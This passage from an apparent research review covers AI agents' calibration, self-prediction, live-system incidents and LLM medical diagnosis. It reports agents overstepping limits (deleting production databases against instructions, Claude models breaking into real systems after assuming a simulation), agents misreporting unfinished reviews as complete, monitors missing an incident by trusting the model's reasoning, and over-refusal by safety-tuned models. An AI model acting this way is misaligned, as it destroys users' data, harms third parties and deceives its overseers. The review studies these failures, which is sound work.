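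In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row, each paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. On average, a model would earn nothing by accepting every offer and 50 cents per offer by accepting only the jobs it could solve. Earlier offers and results stayed in the context, and the instructions described accepting a job and failing as a sign of overconfidence.

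Experience helped some models and not others. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting jobs only about half the time, and its profits rose. It was no better at telling which jobs it would succeed at, but it now declined those it rated least likely to succeed, and its ratings had been somewhat informative from the start. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its acceptance rate and made almost no profit. After eight offers, every model still put its average chance of success above 50%.

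Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the decisions made sense given the estimates. For each level of accumulated profit w, they looked for a threshold p* such that the model accepted jobs above it and declined jobs below it. Such thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. At the threshold, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility function u satisfies:

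p* · u(w + 1) + (1 − p*) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

An agent that cares only about average profit has a threshold of 50%. The models' thresholds were generally higher, which indicates risk aversion. With a threshold of 70%, for example, gaining a dollar is worth only 0.43 times as much as avoiding the loss of one (0.3 / 0.7). The researchers conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational and that poor results came mainly from mistaken estimates.

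These results don't show that an agent uses a similar estimate when nobody asks for one. The model wrote its estimate and its decision in the same short answer, so it may simply have made the two agree. The researchers also checked that utility rose with profit, but the equation guarantees this for any threshold strictly between 0% and 100%.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software-repair tasks and gave a new estimate of their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made them better at distinguishing those tasks from the ones they would fail. Then their confidence slowly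 rose on the tasks they would fail too, and this improvement disappeared. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

### Predicting 77% and achieving 22%

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues compared estimates of success made before, during and after the work. They used 100 harder software tasks, requiring changes to four files on average. A separate agent running the same model made each estimate. Before the work, this agent could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, it saw the proposed fix and judged whether the fix was correct. In another version, it was told to look for faults first. The table gives average estimates, and those in the last column are calculated from the reported overconfidence.

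| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | After looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

If an agent gains 1 for each correct fix and loses 1 for each wrong one, and it trusts Gemini's 77% estimate of success, it expects to average 2 × 0.77 − 1 = +0.54 per task. If it submits every fix, it actually averages 2 × 0.22 − 1 = −0.56, because only 22% of the fixes are correct. Gemini's estimate before the work was even less accurate, at 99%, which would lead the agent to expect +0.98.

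Correcting the average estimate would stop the losses but earn nothing, because an agent that gave every task a 22% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated but submit no fixes. To make a profit, it would have to identify the fixes that work, and doing so perfectly would earn 0.22 per task. Gemini's AUROC after the work was 0.51, so its estimates barely distinguished correct fixes from incorrect ones.

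Seeing the finished work didn't help any of the three models tell successes from failures. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the work and 0.58 after, and Claude's was 0.64 before and 0.55 after. With 100 tasks, differences of this size could be chance, but one case suggests how a finished fix might mislead a reviewer. Before any work on a browser's dark mode, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on a setting whose exact name it couldn't look up. After seeing a plausible-looking fix, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the fix failed.

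Confidence mostly fell during the work. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. It fell by 46 points on successful attempts and 38 on failed ones, so falling confidence was not a useful signal of when to stop. In the 2025 study, the Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, but there the working agent rated itself. Here, a second agent examined the record and was told, among other things, to look for signs of confusion. Whether confidence rises or falls may therefore depend on who makes the estimate and how the question is worded.

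*Last Step Matters* (August 2026) found a similar gap on other long tasks. Halfway through, agents gave themselves a 77% chance of success on average, but only 31% of attempts succeeded. Early in a task, their estimates were a poor guide to which attempts would succeed. The estimates were much better near the end, when the agents had already used most of the resources.

### Asking the model to look for faults

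All three models gave finished work a lower chance of success when they reviewed it for faults. In one case, a one-line fix added a field to a search request but failed. One reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for faults had given it 25%, after noticing that a later function would still leave the field out of the results.

GPT, however, just became more pessimistic overall. Its estimates fell by 11 points on correct fixes and 12 on wrong ones, so a simple statistical correction of the original estimates would have improved calibration more. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on correct fixes and 16 on wrong ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. This suggests that these two models found real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant.

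The fault-finding review cost 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for the ordinary one. Gemini's average estimate was still 62%, so an agent relying on such estimates would often submit fixes that fail if gains and losses were equal. The statistical correction is cheaper, but it requires known results from similar tasks, which an agent in an unfamiliar setting doesn't have.

### Recognising when not to act

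Sometimes an agent should stop because the request or the situation makes success impossible for any agent. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records, that means the agent should decline or ask. A model scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses gets zero.

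The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. Skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at recognising when to stop. Some agents recognised the problem only after causing harm. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one might cancel first, then find no suitable seat, leaving the traveller with no flight. It could have avoided this by checking for seats before cancelling, which doesn't require estimating any probabilities.

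There is little evidence on the newest models. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (November 2026) had models investigate crimes in a simulated city, where a wrong identification scored lower than no answer. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined to answer the questions about shootings, on which every model that answered lost points. They also declined to identify a home that most models identified correctly. GPT-6 Luna declined most often, but was less accurate than the other two on the questions it answered. These models may be better than earlier ones at predicting when they will fail, or they may just decline more readily. Each model attempted each type of task only once, so there are too few results to tell which.

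An agent that doesn't finish a task has to tell the user. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of reviews that were supposed to cover every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the final report claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything. An agent's statement that it has finished is therefore weak evidence that it has, even when the agent could check just by looking at its own record.

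### Predicting one's own behaviour

To predict whether it will succeed at a task, an agent may need to know how it will behave in a situation it hasn't faced. Researchers have long asked whether models have privileged access to such facts about themselves, meaning information that an outsider with the same data lacks. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could predict to some extent which questions they would answer correctly. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models examples in which the first answer was always right. The models then favoured the first answer but gave other reasons for their choices. Van Duijn and colleagues review this work, along with later experiments that altered models' activations, and judge the evidence for privileged access to be mixed.

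*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, August 2026) describes a broader test. In one type of question, a model predicts whether a change to a prompt would change its answer, and the researchers check by running both versions several times. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered one arithmetic problem correctly, with 623, and predicted that adding a short misleading statement wouldn't change their answers. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini did so in all ten.

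A model whose answers rarely change can do well by always predicting "no change". The researchers therefore subtracted the score of a simple rule, based only on the model's usual behaviour, from each model's score. On this measure, the best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 0.147. This somewhat understates the models' ability, because when the simple rule scores 0.8, perfect predictions can add only 0.2. Still, models that were stronger in general weren't consistently better at these predictions.

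Reinforcement learning on questions of this kind raised the average score on held-out datasets for all three open models the researchers trained. Transfer between question types was uneven. Training only on longer conversations helped two of the models on the main benchmark but made the third, Qwen3-8B, worse. The gains didn't depend on a model having special knowledge of itself. In one comparison, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than the trained Llama model did, although another pair of models showed some advantage for self-prediction.

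Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on naturally occurring mistakes. Gemma 3, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs when its parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". Training models to predict the effects of edits like this renaming also improved their predictions on other kinds of prompts, to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. Models trained to predict another model's behaviour did so as well as that other model did after the same training, so this study found no sign of privileged access either.

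*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between models' self-predictions and outside knowledge. It tested models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 on nine kinds of behaviour, such as giving in to pressure and breaking rules. When shown the exact test questions, models' predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28. Asking models about themselves mainly made the answers more flattering. Given only a description of the situation, they predicted a rate of harmful behaviour 15 points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

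In one of the nine tests, models predicted which exam subjects they would do well in. Their predictions correlated 0.43 with their actual results, while the average results of other models correlated 0.83. A developer who wants to know whether an agent will succeed may therefore learn more from how similar models did on the task than from asking the agent, though no such results exist for a truly unfamiliar task.

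Training a model to predict its own behaviour is also difficult because the training can change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found that a model trained on its own record partly described its earlier behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers some evidence to the contrary, as its trained models' predictions fitted their new behaviour better than the old behaviour they were trained to predict.

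### Training and checking for better estimates

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to give better estimates by rewarding them according to how each attempt ended. If c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward is:

1 − (c − Y)²

An agent gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, its average reward is 0.84 when it states 20% and 0.48 when it states 80%.

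Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, completed about a fifth of its household tasks in ALFWorld. Training cut the average gap between its confidence and its success rate from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare, as its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Its ability to distinguish successes from failures in the first three steps improved less, from an AUROC of 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The model got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a text-adventure environment, it did get somewhat better at comparing attempts at the same task, early in each attempt.

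Hathidara trained the agent separately in each environment, so the study doesn't show that the agent's estimates would remain accurate in a new one. An agent that has learned to predict failure in one environment may underestimate its chances of success in an easier one.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a method that may depend less on familiar tasks. It breaks the claim "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims, estimates confidence in each from the record of the agent's actions, and combines the results. For a disk clean-up, the smaller claims might be that 40 gigabytes are now free, that every program still starts, and that a backup exists for each deleted file. On every benchmark in the study, this gave better-calibrated estimates than asking the agent for a single number. But the method works only on actions the agent has already taken, so it can flag a missing backup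 only after the file has been deleted.

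## Misjudged consequences in live computer systems

In Wang, Wen and colleagues' study of failed runs, the agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and those two caused the harm. If the agent had correctly predicted the results of only the other 96, an evaluator who counted every step equally would have scored its predictions at 98%.

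Mistakes matter more in live systems because some of the state is hidden, other people depend on the system, and the agent may be unable to undo its actions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an early irreversible action also limits which corrections are possible later, so the harm it does includes everything that follows from it. Retrying can also do harm. Many systems ignore an exact repeat of a request, but as Wang, Wen and colleagues point out, a language model writes each request afresh, so the second version may differ enough to be processed as a new request.

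### Deleted data

On a Friday in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate environment for testing. When it ran into a problem with login details, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars.

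The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but this prediction was wrong. It also failed to check whether the live system used the same volume, and it disregarded an instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation. Crane confirms that the project had rules against running such commands, but the only evidence for the guess is the agent's own statement.

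Whether anyone could undo the deletion depended on how the agent requested it. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the hosting provider, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made from its dashboard, but the same request through its programming interface took effect at once. An agent that knew only how the dashboard worked would have wrongly predicted that the deletion could be undone. Railway has since recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface.

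In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, describes another case, in which the state changed while the agent was working. Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of the ones it manages. The list was still on an old laptop, so Claude Code, working on a new one, began creating duplicates of everything. Grigorev told it to delete only the duplicates and leave the live system alone. Partway through, the agent unpacked an archive that replaced the new list with the one for the live system. It then suggested deleting everything on the list, and Grigorev, unaware of the change, agreed.

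Fortune (2026) attributed this to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake alone only created duplicates. The harm came when Grigorev and the agent both mispredicted which resources the command would affect. Terraform can show what it will delete before it acts, so reading that preview would have exposed the error. It is less clear that the agent disregarded an instruction, because Grigorev approved the final command. His approval was a weak safeguard because he shared the agent's false belief. Amazon, which hosted the database, restored it from a copy that Grigorev couldn't see.

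The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records a user's report that, in July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI failed to create a folder and carried on as if the folder existed. It then tried to move files there, which overwrote all but one of them. The agent was wrong about the current state and missed a simple check, but the record mentions no instruction against what it did.

In the other case, as *Remediation* recounts, Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database even though he had told it to change nothing. The agent then predicted that restoring the earlier version would be impossible, but Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back. The opposite mistake, wrongly expecting that a change can be undone, also occurs. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user of Google's coding tool reports that its Undo button didn't restore the files. An agent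 that predicts it can undo an action should therefore test that prediction before relying on it.

These reports came to light because something went wrong, so they show how agents misjudge their actions but not how often.

### Discounting evidence that a system is real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet, so actions that would have been harmless in a simulation could harm others.

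Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said this about roughly 1% of the results. These figures exaggerate the gap because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the 1% counts only what the model volunteered.

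Pausing the run at different points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems gives a better comparison. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility, which shows that it could interpret the evidence correctly. By the time it carried out the plan, almost none did, even though there was more evidence that the systems were real.

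Correcting the model's prediction wasn't enough to change its behaviour. With stronger signs of a real system added at one point in the run, Mythos 5 said the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when the inserted evidence included an explicit statement that the system was live.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but mistakenly assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, and it almost never checked. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was working inside a complete replica. It stopped once it realised that the internet was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

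Anthropic also tested how long a reminder to stay within the task's scope keeps working. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

In a simulated version of such a task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the rates may differ in live systems.

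### Judging risk before acting

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,249 situations adapted from records of agents using tools. They stopped each record at a risky moment and asked the model for its next thought and action. They also changed one feature at a time, such as how many people the action would affect, whether anyone could review it first and how reversible it was. In one variation, the user still asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight, but the computer is running an intensive-care monitor instead of video-editing software.

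Some situations offered a safe way to do what the user asked. When there was none, the model had to warn, ask, refuse or propose something else. The table gives the range of unsafe-action rates across models.

| Models | A safe way exists | No safe way exists |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| Other open-weight | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

The frontier group included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models had overtaken by late 2026. The exact rates are uncertain because a panel of judge models agreed with people on 79% of 84 actions, but all 20 models did worse when there was no safe way to do the task. The test covers only the next decision, so it doesn't show whether an agent would notice its mistake a step later.

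Removing the chance to review an action made 45 of 86 previously safe responses unsafe. Increasing the number of people or things affected made 14 of 78 unsafe. In one of the cases without review, the user approved in advance the sharing of customers' data outside the company and then became unavailable. Models that had previously withheld the data now shared it. They may have treated the approval as settling the matter, so the result doesn't show that they failed to foresee the harm.

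Recognising a risk also didn't guarantee a safe action. Even when Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, spelled out the future harm, about half of its actions were unsafe. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) had already identified this gap.

A harness can have a second model judge the agent's actions. In *OSGuard* (2026), this model sees the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action. It either allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe, and gives the agent a reason so that it can propose something else. But the second model can repeat the first one's mistake. Anthropic found that monitors which read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed its incident, because they accepted its reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught these behaviours.

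Reversibility can also be partial or conditional. *POLAR* (2026) scores it from 0 to 1, using descriptions of how an agent's tools relate to each other. An action with an exact inverse can score 1, and a booking that the agent can cancel for a 20% fee could score 0.8. Actions that are reversible only while a condition holds, as with Railway's 48-hour window, score 0 once the condition no longer holds. Actions that permanently use something up or have effects outside the system also score 0.

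### What developers tell models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes misreading the user's goal from making a mistake while pursuing it. To avoid misreading the goal, the model should identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. To reduce the harm from mistakes, it should control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. In March 2026, OpenAI said it expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. It reorganised the Spec in October 2026, partly because more capable models need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

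Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, Claude should also look for ways to keep working on long tasks, such as making choices that are easy to reverse, because waiting for a person can take a lot of time. Pausing for confirmation is more likely to be worth the delay when the next action could be destructive. Anthropic also wants Claude to be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal, and to keep a strong default toward conventional behaviour even when a chain of reasoning seems to justify something unusual.

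Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match these ideals. Mythos 5 did almost exactly what the guidance warns against. A model also needs a way to follow the guidance. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 could not abort its task and then broke into real systems.

Crane concludes that instructions are only advice, and that the systems an agent uses must enforce the limits. Grigorev prefers to deny an agent access to live systems, because a capable agent can often find another way to do what a blocked command would have done. Both remedies work even when the model's prediction is wrong, but Grigorev's also prevents the agent from doing useful work on live systems.

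### When a dry run is worth the delay

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Suppose an agent is about to permanently delete a folder, with a 2% chance of destroying something that would take 100 hours to rebuild. The expected loss from deleting the folder without a dry run is 0.02 × 100 = 2 hours.

Suppose also that a dry run takes 3 minutes and reveals 80% of harmful deletions, but raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones. Each warning takes up half an hour of a person's time. In hours, the expected loss is now:

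- the dry run itself: 0.05
- harm that it misses: 0.02 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.40
- handling warnings: 0.5 × (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.03

The total is about 0.48 hours, so the dry run saves an hour and a half on average. But if the agent instead moves the folder to another disk, and a person can restore it in 15 minutes, acting at once has an expected loss of 18 seconds. The dry run would raise that to about 5 minutes. Dry runs before 200 such moves would add more than 16 hours of delay.

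*The blast radius principle* (2026) recommends moving files this way instead of deleting them, then checking what moved. Before the move, the agent should also check whether the destination already has a file with the same name.

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) sets different rules for a robot's reversible and irreversible actions. The robot may take a reversible action unless it knows that a precondition is false, but it must verify every precondition before taking an irreversible one. Reaching for a spare part in an empty slot wastes a few seconds, but removing a module from a unit that still has power can destroy hardware.

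*CASEL* (2026) describes a harness that calculates risk as the estimated probability of an error multiplied by the harm the error would do. The harness then chooses the option with the lowest combined risk and cost, from options such as acting, checking, asking for approval and stopping. Reversibility determines which options are available, so a sandbox trial never replaces approval for an irreversible commitment.

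Such calculations depend on the agent's estimates, and agents are often overconfident. In the example, the dry run is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above about 1 in 1,000. An agent that estimated the chance at 1 in 10,000 would skip the dry run, even if the true chance was 1 in 50. The robots' rule avoids this problem because it uses no probabilities. But the agent must still classify the action correctly, and Railway's two ways of deleting a volume show how easily it could misclassify it.

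A dry run may also reveal much less than 80% of the harmful cases. It can list the files in a folder without showing that a program reads one of them at start-up. If it revealed only 10% of the harmful cases, the expected loss would be about 1.9 hours, only slightly less than the loss from acting immediately.

Strict verification can prevent useful work, because an agent may never be able to prove that nobody needs a folder. Shang and colleagues found that models with extra safety training refused more often than other open-weight models, even when there was a safe way to do the task. Frontier models rarely refused in those cases, but they still acted unsafely in more than a quarter of the situations where they should have held back.

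## Medical diagnosis from familiar patterns

In medicine, the disease is part of the state, and the symptoms, scans and test results are the observation. A doctor must infer the disease from the observation, then predict what each test or treatment will do. Experienced doctors often recognise a disease within seconds, and a language model can name one just as fast. Such a model shows apparent intuition, which is a quick, confident judgement that looks like an expert's but whose basis the user can't inspect.

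### When a quick judgement deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed on two conditions for trusting a quick judgement. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues are a good guide to what is true or what will happen, and the person must have practised in it for a long time with prompt, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks fail the first. Kahneman and Klein also warned against relying on confidence, since people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

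Some medical judgments are much more reliable than others. Blood tests can identify a hepatitis B infection almost with certainty, but nobody can predict as reliably how long a patient's back pain will last. Language models face a further difficulty because they learn patterns from text. Case reports favour unusual patients and textbooks favour classic ones, so a disease may appear much more or less often in the training data than in a clinic.

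Training also only partly meets the second condition. A model gets an enormous amount of practice with immediate feedback, but the feedback is the next word the author wrote, not what happened to the patient. If the author recorded a wrong diagnosis, training rewards the model for predicting it. Reinforcement learning on questions with verified answers gives better feedback. But most written cases already include the results someone chose to obtain, so they offer little practice in deciding what to find out next.

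Models should therefore diagnose most accurately from complete descriptions of typical cases, and less accurately when one detail contradicts a familiar pattern or when they have to gather the information themselves.

### Models against hospital doctors

Models from late 2025 diagnosed patients better than doctors on busy hospital wards did when the models had complete records. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard et al., 2026) tested ten of these models on patients from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Each record contained doctors' notes, vital signs, laboratory results, scans and radiologists' reports. Panels of two specialists studied 300 cases and agreed on a reference diagnosis for each. Three language models then scored the diagnoses from the ten models and the original ward doctors against that reference, on a scale from 1 to 5.

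| Source of diagnosis | Diagnosis | Alternatives considered | Patient safety | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (highest) | 3.36 | 3.04 | 3.50 | 3.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (lowest) | 2.91 | 2.57 | 2.98 | 2.87 |
| Ward doctors | 2.72 | 1.99 | 2.54 | 2.50 |

The safety score estimates how risky it would be to base a patient's care on the given diagnosis instead of the panel's. All ten models outscored the ward doctors, and GPT-5.1 did better than the doctors in at least 79% of cases. The researchers had chosen 161 of the cases because the models and the ward doctors disagreed, but GPT-5.1 had a similar lead on the other 139, which they had picked largely at random.

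Some of the gap is due to record-keeping. Ward notes often lacked a structured list of alternative diagnoses, and scores for alternatives account for about a quarter of GPT-5.1's lead (0.21 of 0.85 points). The ward doctors also worked under time pressure, while the models received a record that researchers assembled afterwards.

The models may have outperformed the specialists in some cases. The most senior specialists reviewed 20 cases where the models and the original panels disagreed most. Scored against the senior specialists' diagnoses, GPT-5.1 got 3.29 and the panels got 2.57. This doesn't show that the models are better in general, because any mistakes by the panels would be concentrated in cases like these. The senior specialists could also see the models' answers, which may have influenced them.

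The models had a good deal of help from doctors, who had already chosen the tests and interpreted many of the results. Bassett and colleagues excluded cases that lacked an essential test, such as a suspected stroke without a brain scan. They also accidentally ran the study once with radiologists' reports too blurred to read. The models scored about 6% higher on average with readable reports, even though they had the scans both times.

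In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Harsha Nori and colleagues (2025) removed some of this help by making the model ask questions and order tests itself in difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A harness running OpenAI's o3 diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly, compared with about 20% for practising physicians. The physicians were generalists working without search engines or other outside help, so the comparison overstates the model's advantage over a doctor in normal practice. The result still shows that models can gather information well in a suitable harness.

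### Whether a good explanation rules out pattern matching

Bassett and colleagues also asked whether the models reason like physicians or only match superficial patterns. Each model had to explain its diagnosis, and the jury scored the explanation. The diagnosis and explanation scores correlated at 0.85 and never differed by 3 points or more. The researchers concluded that this agreement rules out superficial pattern matching.

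That conclusion doesn't follow, because a pattern matcher would probably produce the same correlation. Suppose a model recognises hepatitis B from a familiar combination of jaundice and blood results. It can then list the textbook reasons for that diagnosis, which will resemble the specialists' reasons, so both scores will be high. If it wrongly answers gallstones, it will list the reasons for gallstones, and both scores will be low.

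The scoring may also have strengthened the correlation, since the same jury judged both. Bassett and colleagues define a good explanation as one that matches the panel's, but they report that the jury never saw the panel's reasoning or the patient's notes. The jury would therefore have had little basis for judging an explanation except whether it fitted the right diagnosis.

A model can also explain its reasoning well and still give a wrong answer. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, scored 1,008 written records of models' reasoning about blood cancers. Of these, 91% passed a threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning, but the average accuracy of the models in the study was 56%. Models with better explanations still tended to give better answers (correlation 0.56).

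A more direct test is to change a finding that should change the diagnosis, and see whether the model's answer changes too.

### Changing one decisive finding

The Einstellung effect occurs when a habitual answer blocks a better one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water using jugs. People who had practised a long method kept using it when a much shorter one would have worked.

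*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden, knife-like chest pain, breathlessness, a fast heartbeat, low oxygen and a family history of collapsed lung. The two cases differ only in his own medical history. In the control case, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the trap case, he has had a clot in a deep vein, which points to a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks blood flow in the lungs. The baseline model diagnosed a collapsed lung in both cases.

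The table gives results as percentages. The last two columns cover only pairs in which the model got the control case right, and the final column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Control case correct | Both cases correct | Kept the old diagnosis | Changed to the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 15.8 | 51.9 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 11.0 | 60.9 | 20 |
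| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 12.4 | 43.0 | 29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 11.9 | 43.5 | 29 |

The last column gives reason to doubt Chen and colleagues' conclusion that models with more diagnostic ability have stronger habits and so keep the old diagnosis more often when the evidence changes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B followed the changed evidence to the correct diagnosis equally often. GPT-5 kept the old diagnosis more often, while the other two more often chose a third diagnosis that was also wrong.

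The researchers had GPT-5 sort the errors of three models into types, and experts checked a subset. In about 35% of GPT-5's own errors, its reasoning never mentioned the decisive finding (blindness). In 43%, it mentioned the finding but didn't work out what it implied (underthinking). In 22%, it explained the finding away (overthinking), for instance by inventing a mechanism that made it fit the old diagnosis. Pointing out the finding might help only with the first type, since in the others the model had already mentioned it.

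A harness helped Qwen3-32B somewhat, mostly with ordinary diagnosis. It made the model list the patient's findings separately from its first guess, look up evidence that distinguished the candidate diseases, and penalise any diagnosis whose expected signs were missing. It also used experience from 853 training cases drawn from the same source. Accuracy on the control cases rose from 40% to 69%, but among pairs with a correct control case, the share of correct changes rose only from 29% to 35%.

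These cases are less clear-cut than their labels make them seem. A past clot makes an embolism more likely, but it doesn't rule out a collapsed lung, and a doctor would probably order a scan before deciding. The researchers also selected cases in which the correct disease and its closest rival had almost the same probability in the source data, so even the control cases may not have had an obvious answer. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and accepted 96% of them, but the study compares models only with other models, so it doesn't show how often doctors would make the same mistakes.

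### What it costs to overlook a finding

Some diseases are much more common than others in a clinic, which makes a habitual answer look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 patients each have either disease A or disease B. Before anyone checks for a certain finding, the probability of A is 0.9 and the probability of B is 0.1. The finding occurs in 2% of patients with A and 80% of those with B.

| | Has the finding | Lacks the finding | Total |
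|---|---|---|---|
| Disease A | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Disease B | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| All | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Among the 98 patients with the finding, 80 have B, so Bayes' rule gives:

P(B | finding) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) ≈ 0.82

A model that overlooks the finding still answers A and is wrong about 82% of these patients. Yet its accuracy over all 1,000 patients is 90%, compared with 96.2% for a model that uses the finding. The difference is only about 6 percentage points, even though the first model misses every case of B and the second misses a fifth of them. A benchmark with the usual mix of patients could therefore give a high score to a model that always names the most common disease.

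### Real patients who look alike

*SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of patients from real intensive-care records, rather than on invented or edited cases. For each patient, the model received up to 448 measurements from the first 24 hours in intensive care and had to say whether the patient had a particular disease. In some pairs, the two patients looked alike on the measurements most relevant to that disease, but only one had it. In other pairs, both patients had the disease but looked very different. A pair counted as correct only if the model was right about both patients.

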